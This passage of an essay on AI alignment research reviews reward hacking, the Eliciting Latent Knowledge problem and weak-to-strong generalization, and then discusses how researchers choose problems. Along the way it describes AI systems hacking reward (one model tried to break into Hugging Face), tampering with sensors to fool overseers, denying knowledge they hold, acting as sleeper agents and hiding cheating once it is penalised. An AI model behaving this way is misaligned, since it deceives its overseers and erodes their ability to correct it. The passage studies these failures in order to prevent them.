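Researchers soon built experiments on the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds, where the agent receives one reward and the experimenters score it on a second measure hidden from the agent. Two standard algorithms learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but failed the tasks where that reward differed from what the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with the difference. The experiments were useful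 because they let other teams measure the failure and try to reduce it.

Some of the five problems were less well formulated than their names suggest. To discourage side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but this requires a way to measure change. If the measure is distance from the room's initial state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still avoids this, but a robot carrying a heavy box can cause damage by suddenly standing still. Another idea was to penalise the robot's potential influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, and the robot might smash a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which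 calls the 2016 paper a landmark, points out roughly the difficulty that worried people in the first place: to avoid bad side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it.

The 2016 paper concentrates on systems that exploit a faulty formula or learn from too little data. Apart from remarks like the one about trip wires, it has little on systems that recognise a test and behave differently in it. Later lists had similar gaps. Hendrycks restricted the list he co-wrote to problems suited to machine learning experiments, and acknowledged that many other alignment problems "have yet to be concretized". Lists of concrete problems tend to leave out even important problems if nobody has yet made them concrete.

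By 2026, reward hacking could be explained with real examples instead of an imaginary robot. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. The essay argues that an attempt to take over a government would require only smarter models, not a new kind of behaviour. Developers can penalise the hacks they find, but this could produce models that still seek reward and are better at avoiding the penalty.

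### A diamond in a vault

The child in Cotra's essay could not check on an adult who hid the evidence well enough. Later in 2021, Cotra and the ARC researchers Christiano and Xu turned this difficulty into a much more precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which asks the reader to imagine an AI system that guards a diamond.

The system runs a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to understand, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage.

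People would see the same footage of a safe diamond if someone had stolen it and tampered with the camera or left a convincing fake. Nothing in the search favors plans that keep the diamond safe over plans that only make it look safe. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough system might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues also disliked the idea of adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

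But the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. That representation is part of its latent knowledge. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" This question is about the outside world, so nobody has to decide what the system wants or whether it is lying.

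Training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, would not guarantee honest answers to hard questions, because two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator turns the predictor's internal model of the vault into an answer. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

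| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, so they can't distinguish the reporters. If the people who label the footage sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

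Christiano and colleagues test ideas for solving ELK in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely but must be possible. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is implausible, the strategy fails and the builder has to think of another.

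In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the observers. Suppose there are a hundred ways to tamper with the camera. The operator uses one of them, while an observer checks only three others and finds nothing wrong. If the operator labels the footage, a reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong, and training will favour the direct translator. The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons like a human but checks for all hundred tricks. It passes training, then fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

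The builder next suggests using AI assistants to teach people the missing science. The breaker answers that finding explanations people can understand may take far more computation than training a network that only predicts well. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold probably takes less computation than training one that can also explain why. A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than the unsafe system needs, so people may never understand as much as the system does. Finally, the builder proposes giving people the best available predictive model directly, but the breaker points out that the model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

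Strategies that would probably work in practice can lose this game. Christiano and colleagues accept this because a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, before researchers have time to replace it. Examples worked out on paper are also much quicker to study than real systems. The breaker's counterexample is valid only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it has the information to know that.

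The formulation was clear enough for outsiders to work on. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest in early 2022, receiving 197 proposals and awarding $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC had not expected so many people to arrive at similar ideas. Perhaps there are only a few natural approaches, but the entrants had also all read the same report, which may have steered them towards the same ones.

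One prizewinning idea, which resembles Hadamard's continuity condition, is to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. In the example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera with a film of the diamond on it. This takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, whereas the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly.

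ARC gave prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had published, though none solved the problem. It then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

Other researchers have run experiments on easier versions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models, in which simple detectors recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One model answered as though it knew the user was female, but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective way to reveal such secrets was to write the beginning of a response and let the model continue it. The experimenters could score their methods because they had planted the secrets themselves,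 whereas in the vault problem nobody knows the correct answers, and the tampering may involve concepts that people don't have.

ELK also does not specify how probable its scenarios are. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the scenarios "may or may not come up in practice". The problem covers only straightforward questions with clear answers, so it does not address cases where people would disagree about what counts as tampering.

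Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard. The problem is still open. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to study a related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher there reports that nobody has managed to state this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

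ARC adopted a more concrete goal in 2025, which its progress report *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. This could matter for safety because samples easily miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC hopes to estimate such risks by analysing the network's internal calculations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success in estimating the average output of wide, simple networks with random starting values. ARC calls this an early step because these networks have not been trained. *Returning to ARC* estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

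### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) began with a similar worry in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Developers train assistants on human ratings, but people won't be able to reliably rate a superhuman model's work, such as a million lines of extremely complicated code. Earlier research had mostly either tackled this problem in theory or studied people supervising models they could still check.

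Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the superhuman one. They first trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the strong model, the student, on those labels. To see how well the student could have done, they also trained the strong model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the student's improvement over its supervisor as a share of the largest improvement the ceiling allows:

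PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is:

(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in earlier training, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. But it could also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, much as the human simulator does in ELK, and a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

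When the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, small measurement errors can change the PGR a lot. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, one extra point for the student raises the PGR by 0.5. The PGR also doesn't measure how serious the student's mistakes are. In the first example, if the scores are percentages, the student still gets a quarter of the answers wrong, and those mistakes could be trivial or dangerous.

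Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every case, but the size of the gain varied a lot.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size |
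| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The results were weakest on predicting preferences, the task closest to alignment, since developers use preference predictors to train assistants. The gains on the other tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well weak supervision would work for alignment.

Measuring PGR made it easy to test possible improvements. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, the median PGR on the language questions rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student. On chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, helped. Neither method worked in every setting, but anyone with two models of different sizes could run similar experiments without human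 participants or access to the most advanced models.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their setup differs from people supervising a superhuman model. For example, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from so much human writing, and this could make human mistakes easy to copy. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting their small supervisors, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. That result is encouraging only if human mistakes are equally hard for a superhuman model to copy, and human mistakes may be of a different kind.

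The second difference is that the students' training data probably included examples of people performing many of the tasks, such as online answers to simple science questions. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in human writing, which could make it harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in an experiment with image models. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures, yet it did much better than the weak model that supervised it. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on earlier exposure to human answers, although recognising pictures is not a superhuman task.

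Burns and colleagues also note that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, and that these may learn in qualitatively different ways. The experiments left out complicated tasks, such as writing long programs, and the step in which an assistant learns from the preference predictor and might exploit its faults. They suggest checking how much the differences matter by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model and comparing the results.

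Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers. Researchers have them today, but with a superhuman model they would have no ceiling to compare with. On the language questions, using the correct answers to choose the best moment to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues called this "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method, since a supervisor without the answers couldn't use it. The student also has no reason to work against its supervisor, so a high PGR is little evidence about a model that deliberately hides what it can do.

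Later work has explained some of the results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved, under certain assumptions, that a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also found that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and what the training rewards, and warned against training the student for too long, because it starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on raising PGR. It chose this problem because success has a single objective measure, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

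### Easy to measure or close to the worry?

Of the three formulations, weak-to-strong generalisation is the easiest to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call it "outcome-gradable", meaning that an agreed score can determine whether an attempt has succeeded. How close it is to the original worry depends on whether a small model's mistakes resemble a human's, which a higher PGR can't show. The experiment with children would be slower and produce fewer numbers, but it might be more informative.

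ELK is the closest to the worry that prompted it, but nobody can score a proposed solution. The main sign of progress is that clever people have failed to find a counterexample, which depends on who is looking and how hard they try. ARC's more recent problems have clearer tests but concern networks that have no knowledge to elicit. ARC may need methods that work on random networks before it can analyse trained ones, just as Simon's architect had to design a heating system before finishing the house. Nobody yet knows whether the parts will fit together.

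Reward hacking came closer to the original worry without anyone reformulating the problem. In 2017 it occurred in tiny simulated worlds, and by 2026 it occurred in powerful models. But it also became harder to measure. Experimenters know exactly what an agent did in a simulated world, whereas the developer of a real product can count only the hacks that somebody notices. If the count falls after the developer starts penalising hacks, the model may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it.

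## How can an alignment researcher choose among problems?

A researcher starting out today could try to raise PGR, look for a way past the counterexamples to ELK proposals, or study how to catch reward hacks in a product that people already use. Any of these could take a year. Senior scientists have written plenty of advice about choosing problems, almost all of it based on their own experience. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing researchers who follow the advice with those who don't, so readers have to judge it by its reasoning, some of which applies poorly to alignment.

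### Important problems and ways to attack them

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to eat lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and later which of those problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was unimportant and unlikely to lead to anything important, and they stopped welcoming him at lunch. He told this story in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, which researchers still recommend to one another.

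Hamming considered a problem important only if somebody had an attack on it, meaning a reasonable way to start. He said time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems because nobody had an attack on them, even though they would make their inventor rich and famous. He advised scientists to keep ten or twenty big problems in mind and to drop other work when a new result suggests an attack on one of them.

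Some researchers doubt that anyone has a reasonable attack on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. If they are right, Hamming's definition makes the problem unimportant. Physicists can ignore antigravity without harm, but AI developers will keep building more capable systems whether or not anyone knows how to control them. It makes more sense to treat the search for an attack as a separate research problem with its own odds of success. ELK was partly a search of this kind.

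Medawar's rule kept importance and solubility separate, and so does a diagram that a biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel uses with students. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, puts feasibility on one axis, measured for instance by how long the project should take, and interest on the other, meaning how much the project would add to knowledge. Here are four alignment projects with invented scores out of ten:

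| Project | Feasibility | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Translate an existing sycophancy test into another language | 9 | 2 |
| Measure whether models behave differently when they suspect a test | 6 | 6 |
| Build another simulated world for reward hacking | 5 | 4 |
| Solve ELK | 1 | 10 |

The third project is worse than the second on both axes, so a researcher can cross it off. The other three form a Pareto front, meaning that switching from any one of them to another gains on one axis and loses on the other. Crossing projects off is useful because, according to Alon, many projects in science are both difficult and uninteresting, partly because people assume that hard work must be good work. But the result depends on the scores, so if the simulated world deserved a 7 for interest, the researcher has discarded a good project.

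Alon uses career stage to choose between the projects on the front, since the diagram doesn't rank them. New graduate students need an easy project that gives them quick feedback and some confidence, and their second project can be more ambitious. Postdoctoral researchers have little time, so they need a project that scores fairly well on both axes. The head of a new laboratory, who may spend ten years or more in the same area, can take on a grand challenge if it divides into smaller projects.

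Alon also thinks that interest is subjective, and that scientists listen too much to what others find interesting. One remedy is to ask which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. Another is to trust questions that have kept coming back for months or years over ideas from the past few days. Such questions resemble the crescive problems that did so well in DiMaggio's list of publications. These remedies may help a biologist resist fashion, but they are a poor guide to importance in alignment, because whether a method stops a model from deceiving its developers doesn't depend on who enjoys studying it. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah advises against forcing yourself to do work that bores you, even if you think it matters more, because you will do it much less effectively. The aim is to reach a point where the problems you think are most important also excite you.

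### How long to spend choosing

New students and postdocs in Alon's laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem. They read, talk and plan during that time, and then the laboratory celebrates the start of the research. Alon argues that a project that looks doable in months typically takes years, so a week spent choosing can save far more time later. He admits that people with grant deadlines may not be able to wait.

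The Stanford bioengineer Michael Fischbach also tells students to take months to choose a problem. He and his late mentor, Christopher Walsh, developed a course on choosing problems and published their framework in *Cell* in 2024 as *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), the framework warns against choosing a problem because it is easy, joining a trend too late, and specialising so much that the answer is no use to anyone. Fischbach says that students value the slower process, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they chose better problems.

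The decision trees come from Fischbach's observation that no real project follows its original plan. A researcher who chooses a project is choosing a set of possible paths, and can switch when one is blocked. Suppose an alignment researcher wants to train a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify false statements. If the detector works in new kinds of situation, the next step is to try a larger model. If it works only on the topics it was trained on, the researcher can study what it has learned instead. If it finds nothing, the collection of false statements could still make a good behavioural test. A project with a useful result on every branch is safer than one with a single path to success, even if the best outcome is the same.

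Fischbach recommends regularly stepping back from the daily work to check which branch the project is on, and calls this the "altitude dance". He puts the right mixture at about 90% doing and 10% re-evaluating. (Anthropic has since turned the framework into a set of instructions for its AI assistant, *Scientific Problem Selection Skills*.)

Spending three months on planning is worthwhile if the alternative is spending years on the wrong experiment. But alignment researchers who work with language models can often try an idea in an afternoon, and some of them think that planning for so long is a mistake.

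### Starting from the goal or from a result

Backward chaining means starting from the final goal, such as a superhuman system that people can safely correct, and working out what has to be true to reach it. Forward chaining means starting from something that looks promising now and building on it.

Schulman (2020) makes a similar distinction for machine learning in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, advice for newcomers that he first wrote for an OpenAI fellowship programme. According to the guide, as quoted in *chase capability*, an idea-driven researcher reads a paper about how to do something and thinks of a way to do it better, whereas a goal-driven researcher picks a new ability that AI systems should have and solves whatever stands in the way. Schulman prefers the goal-driven approach. One good reason to prefer it is that people who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas,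 as the organisers of the ELK contest discovered.

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, works in both directions but thinks alignment researchers underrate forward chaining. In *How I select alignment research projects*, he gives the example of situational awareness, which is how much a model knows about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. He had not ranked this problem against others, but he knew that other people considered it important. He woke up with an idea for a question to ask the models and got an interesting response, which gave him something definite to discuss. After about a day of experiments like this, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

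Perez argues that people have discussed many alignment topics for years without turning them into experiments, and that a quick result can make these discussions much more productive. He thinks this works best when a new kind of model has just appeared and many discoveries are easy to make. Around the time of GPT-3, for example, few alignment researchers worked on language models.

He starts from the goal when a safety problem has a deadline. At the time of the interview, he was working on making models resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful help, because he expected models to be able to do serious harm fairly soon. Thinking first is also better when an experiment can't reduce the uncertainty. Before the "sleeper agents" project, which showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour from a model, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week working out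 what kind of failure would be worth demonstrating.

When choosing between projects, Perez considers it a bad sign if an experiment takes more than a day, because it can't run overnight and give an answer in the morning, and a worse sign if the first result requires a month of preparation. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, such as training models on human ratings, which may have taken a skilled team many months to get working. He also writes a two-page document on the problem, the proposed solution and the experiments, then asks people he respects to criticise it. The most relevant criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

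Projects that make slow progress are especially dangerous because there is never an obvious moment to stop. Perez suggests comparing them with the best alternative instead of asking whether they are worth anything. He once had contractors writing test questions about models' undesirable tendencies, such as seeking power, and each round took about a week. He was convinced that it should be easier, so he spent a weekend getting a language model to write the questions, and by the end he had a set of working tests. He had no trouble dropping his main project because this one was so much more promising. He advises newcomers against running two projects at once, but they can learn about alternatives by talking to people.

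John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of agents, commented on the interview that he would not point to Perez as an example of someone who chooses good projects. He summarised Perez's method as working forward from what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He argued that such projects will reliably produce publications but have almost no counterfactual impact, because somebody else would probably have done something similar. Wentworth's own principles, in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), start with tackling the hardest problems directly. He complains that the most common failure is to look for clever ways around them, often by leaving the hard part to some future AI. He has since made the same complaint about most of the field.

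Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects, and that the forward-chaining part is controversial among the alignment researchers who use that forum. His approach assumes that some existing lines of research are fairly promising and that too few people are pursuing them, so one fast worker might double the amount of good work on one of them. He agrees that this is the wrong approach if the existing lines are poor or already get more attention than they deserve. He also endorsed backward chaining, and said he had chosen the sleeper agents project that way.

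The disagreement is mostly about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. Wentworth's claim that someone else would have done the same work can be partly checked by looking for near-duplicates of a project in the following year or two. Perez says that when he talks to another group apparently working on his problem, they are almost always doing something different. This is evidence against literal duplication, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the field can learn the same thing from two different experiments.

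A newcomer should probably be more cautious about forward chaining than Perez is. He says it works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can check the general direction, and research on human genes suggests the risk when thousands of people build on whatever already has good tools and attention. But his main complaint is about newcomers who spend one to three months reading criticism of every approach and become too discouraged to try any. An hour-long experiment will often teach them more than another week of reading, as long as they don't assume that starting it means they have chosen a problem.

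### Choosing a harder problem to get faster answers

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, uses a method that starts from the goal and also gives him quick feedback. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes playing both builder and breaker in a game like ELK's. He wants to rule out systems that strategically deceive people and resist correction, so he looks for a training method that costs little more than ordinary training and for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it would produce such a system.

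A method that works in every plausible case is harder to find than one that usually works, but Christiano gives reasons why the research may be easier. Researchers can study extreme, simple cases, since the method has to work there too. They also don't need to predict what future AI systems will be like. And they can rule out an idea in an afternoon by thinking of a plausible story in which it fails, instead of waiting years for feedback from a superhuman model.

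Christiano tested the idea of searching for models of the world that people can understand and that predict the data well. In his story of how this could fail, the AI system simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulated computer. Adding concepts that people recognise, such as "person" or "diamond", makes this model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But he could repair the story by supposing that the system used simpler concepts that were still alien to people, so he went back to improving the original idea.

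If every method fails, the next step is to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible. Christiano would count this as a second kind of success, so both main outcomes of the project would be useful. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, and he wanted theoretical and experimental work done in parallel.

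The method depends heavily on what counts as plausible. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to abandon an approach. Shah noted that people had raised the main objection to one of Christiano's earlier approaches years before he moved on. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. He added that he had nearly always been able to tell such a story about the earlier approach, and that there is no clear line between changing an approach a lot and starting a new one. A researcher can therefore use the method to find a problem with an approach, but still has to judge whether to repair the approach or abandon it.

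Christiano grants that the problem is very imprecise, but points out that modern cryptography began in much the same way. Cryptographers told stories about how somebody might learn part of a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into formal definitions. This is a reasonable defence of starting with a vague problem, but it gives a researcher no way to judge how many years to wait for formal definitions, which alignment researchers have yet to agree on.

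### Getting more feedback on taste

Advice like this helps people ask better questions about a project, but they still have to estimate how likely it is to work and how much it would matter. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, thinks people mostly learn to do this by seeing the results of many research decisions. He compares a new researcher's intuition to a neural network at the start of training, which performs badly and needs a lot of varied data.

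The comparison implies that people will learn some parts of taste much sooner than others. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether the project was a good idea. Nanda therefore suggests that newcomers rely on mentors or established research directions for the big choices at first, and prefer projects that give intermediate results. They can also learn more from each decision by writing down what they expect and reviewing it afterwards. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, they can predict the answer. If the prediction is wrong, they can find out what the mentor knew or considered that they didn't, and repeat the reasoning back in their own words.

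Olah had made a similar diagnosis. His *Research Taste Exercises* suggests having a mentor rate a list of ideas, among other exercises. Another is to pay attention when other people try an idea you once had, and compare their results with what you expected. Researchers who brainstorm a lot may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so this lets them learn about ideas they turned down without testing them themselves. Studies of working scientists lack this kind of record of how rejected ideas turned out.

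Other exercises aim to correct the influence of the people around you. Olah recommends interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, reading the history of science to see why some people pursued directions their contemporaries ignored, and stating the strongest case for a neighbouring school whose taste you don't share. He also passes on Rachel Prudden's suggestion to imagine that another group has published the paper you are planning and ask whether you would be excited to read it. He suggests that people who have become attached to one direction take a week or two every year or so to list the best alternatives and decide what they would choose if starting again.

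Researchers who learn from a mentor also learn the mentor's mistakes. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy told Olah that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everyone had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be heard from.

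Nanda's comparison depends on feedback eventually arriving, which it does in most fields, if slowly. But an alignment researcher may learn that a paper was popular, or that a method worked on current models, and never find out whether the work would have made a superhuman system safer. Someone who learns from popularity will probably get better at choosing popular projects. The exercises look sensible and require little effort, but it would take many years to find out whether they work.

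### A worked comparison

Some rough arithmetic can make the guesses behind a choice easier to see. A simple measure is the expected value of a project for each month of work:

value per month = value if it succeeds × chance of success × researcher's share / months

The researcher's share is the part of the value that would have been lost if they had done something else. Project A is an ambitious attempt at a problem few others are working on. Project B improves a popular method, and somebody else would probably have made much of the same progress soon. The numbers are invented.

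| | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Share | Months | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 5% | 80% | 12 | 0.33 |
| Project B | 10 | 60% | 30% | 4 | 0.45 |

B looks better, although A would be worth ten times as much if it succeeded. The result depends heavily on the researcher's share, which Wentworth and Perez disagree about. If the researcher's share of B were 22% instead of 30%, the two projects would be about equal. If it were close to zero, as Wentworth believes it is for projects like this, B would hardly be worth doing.

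Now suppose that the researcher can spend a month testing the riskiest part of A. The test succeeds a quarter of the time. If it does, A's chance of success rises to 20% for the 12 months of work that follow, and if it doesn't, the researcher gives up. The overall chance of success is still 25% × 20% = 5%, so the expected value is the same as before:

0.25 × 0.20 × 100 × 0.8 = 4

But three times out of four the researcher stops after one month, so the expected time falls from 12 months to 4:

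1 + 0.25 × 12 = 4

A's value per month is now 4 / 4 = 1.0, more than twice B's. The test greatly reduces the time lost if A fails, though it doesn't make A more likely to succeed. This gain depends on the researcher having something equally good to do with the time saved.

The central idea of *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) is to start with whatever gives the most information per hour of work. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, noticed that people tend to do the easy parts of a project first, then find that the hard part can't work and have to throw everything away. Doing the hardest part first isn't always right either, because it may take a long time.

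Suppose a project needs two things to go right, a tricky 12-hour calculation with a 90% chance of success and an unfamiliar 2-hour task with a 65% chance. If the calculation comes first and fails, the researcher saves the 2 hours that the other task would have taken, for an average saving of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours. If the unfamiliar task comes first, the average saving is 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 hours. Steinhardt also gives a rule that works for any number of tasks, which is to start with the one that has the highest failure rate:

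failure rate = −ln(chance of success) / time

For project A, the rate is about 1.39 a month for the test and 0.13 a month for the rest of the work, so the test should come first. If the researcher left the test until the end, the expected time would be 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 12.2 months, and nearly all the benefit would be lost.

The example assumes that project A never works after a failed test, but real tests are less reliable. Steinhardt warns that people often conclude from a failed experiment that the whole approach has failed, when they may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. If some of A's 5% chance remains after a failed test, a successful test raises the chance to less than 20%. A with the test still beats B as long as a successful test raises the chance to more than 9%. If the test gives no information, the chance stays at 5% and A yields 0.25 a month, which is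 worse than A with no test.

A good test must therefore target the reason the approach might be impossible. One of Steinhardt's methods is to cheat on a difficult component to see how well the rest could work at best. For instance, before spending months on a better way to label a model's statements as true or false, a researcher could train the detector on a small set with perfect labels. If the detector still fails, better labelling is unlikely to fix it. The ceiling in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments serves a similar purpose.

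Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project about every four months, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed. Better evidence comes from structural biology, where laboratories try to determine the three-dimensional shapes of molecules and have to decide every day which of many projects to continue. *Exploit or Explore?* used records of more than 300,000 such projects to simulate laboratories that never spent effort just to learn which projects were promising, and found that their output and citations would have fallen substantially. However, the real laboratories could see whether each attempt had produced a structure, and they had thousands of similar projects to learn from, while an alignment researcher may have three or four with little in common.

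Even with a good test, doing projects like A would be hard on a career. One success takes 20 attempts on average, which at 4 months each is 80 months, or nearly seven years. A researcher doing projects like B would have a success about every seven months.

### When the guess about value decides

The test changed A's value per month by a factor of three, but the guess that A is worth 100 could easily be wrong by more than that.

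| Value of A if it succeeds | A without the test, per month | A with the test, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 135 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 10.00 |

B yields 0.45 in every case. B is better if A is worth less than 45, even when the test is available, and A is better if it is worth more than 135, even without the test. A researcher who is unsure whether A is worth 10 or 1,000 won't learn much from estimating the chance of success more carefully.

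Some alignment researchers try to estimate a project's value. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, a list by the researcher Dane Sherburn, suggests asking whether you can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. It suggests that a rough model of how many "microdooms" the project would avert is better still. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of that catastrophe, so with about eight billion people alive, averting one would save 8,000 lives on average. One reader wondered whether any project by a single researcher could achieve that much.

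If A and B each remove a fixed share of the total risk from AI, people who disagree about the size of that risk should still rank the two projects the same way. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% will value both far more than someone who thinks it is 0.1%, which matters when deciding whether to work on alignment at all but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes when people disagree about which failures cause the danger. Suppose A would help only if models learn to deceive their developers deliberately, and is worth 300 in that case. A researcher who gives this a one-in-three chance should value A at 100, and one who gives it one in thirty should value it at 10. With the test, A yields 1.0 a month for the first researcher and 0.1 for the second, so they should choose different projects. The one-month test can't show whose estimate is right.

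A researcher can still look for quick ways to find out that a project isn't valuable. One from Sherburn's list is to imagine the possible results and ask whether any would change your mind, which takes about an hour. Perez's two-page document takes a few days, and the researcher can ask reviewers to assume that the project succeeds completely and say what anyone would then do differently. Ideally, one reviewer disagrees with the researcher about where the danger lies. That reviewer probably won't settle whether A is worth 10 or 100, but might notice that no developer could use the result, which would be worth knowing before spending even a month on the test.

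## Is alignment research drifting toward easy problems?

A good reviewer can tell one researcher that a project wouldn't matter even if it succeeded, but nobody can do this for a whole field. A field may end up working on the wrong problems even if each person in it chooses sensibly. John Wentworth, who criticised Perez's way of choosing projects, thinks this has happened to alignment research.

Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. "Streetlighting" means working on a problem because it is easy, when the important problem is a different one. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers are doing it.

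### Wentworth's argument

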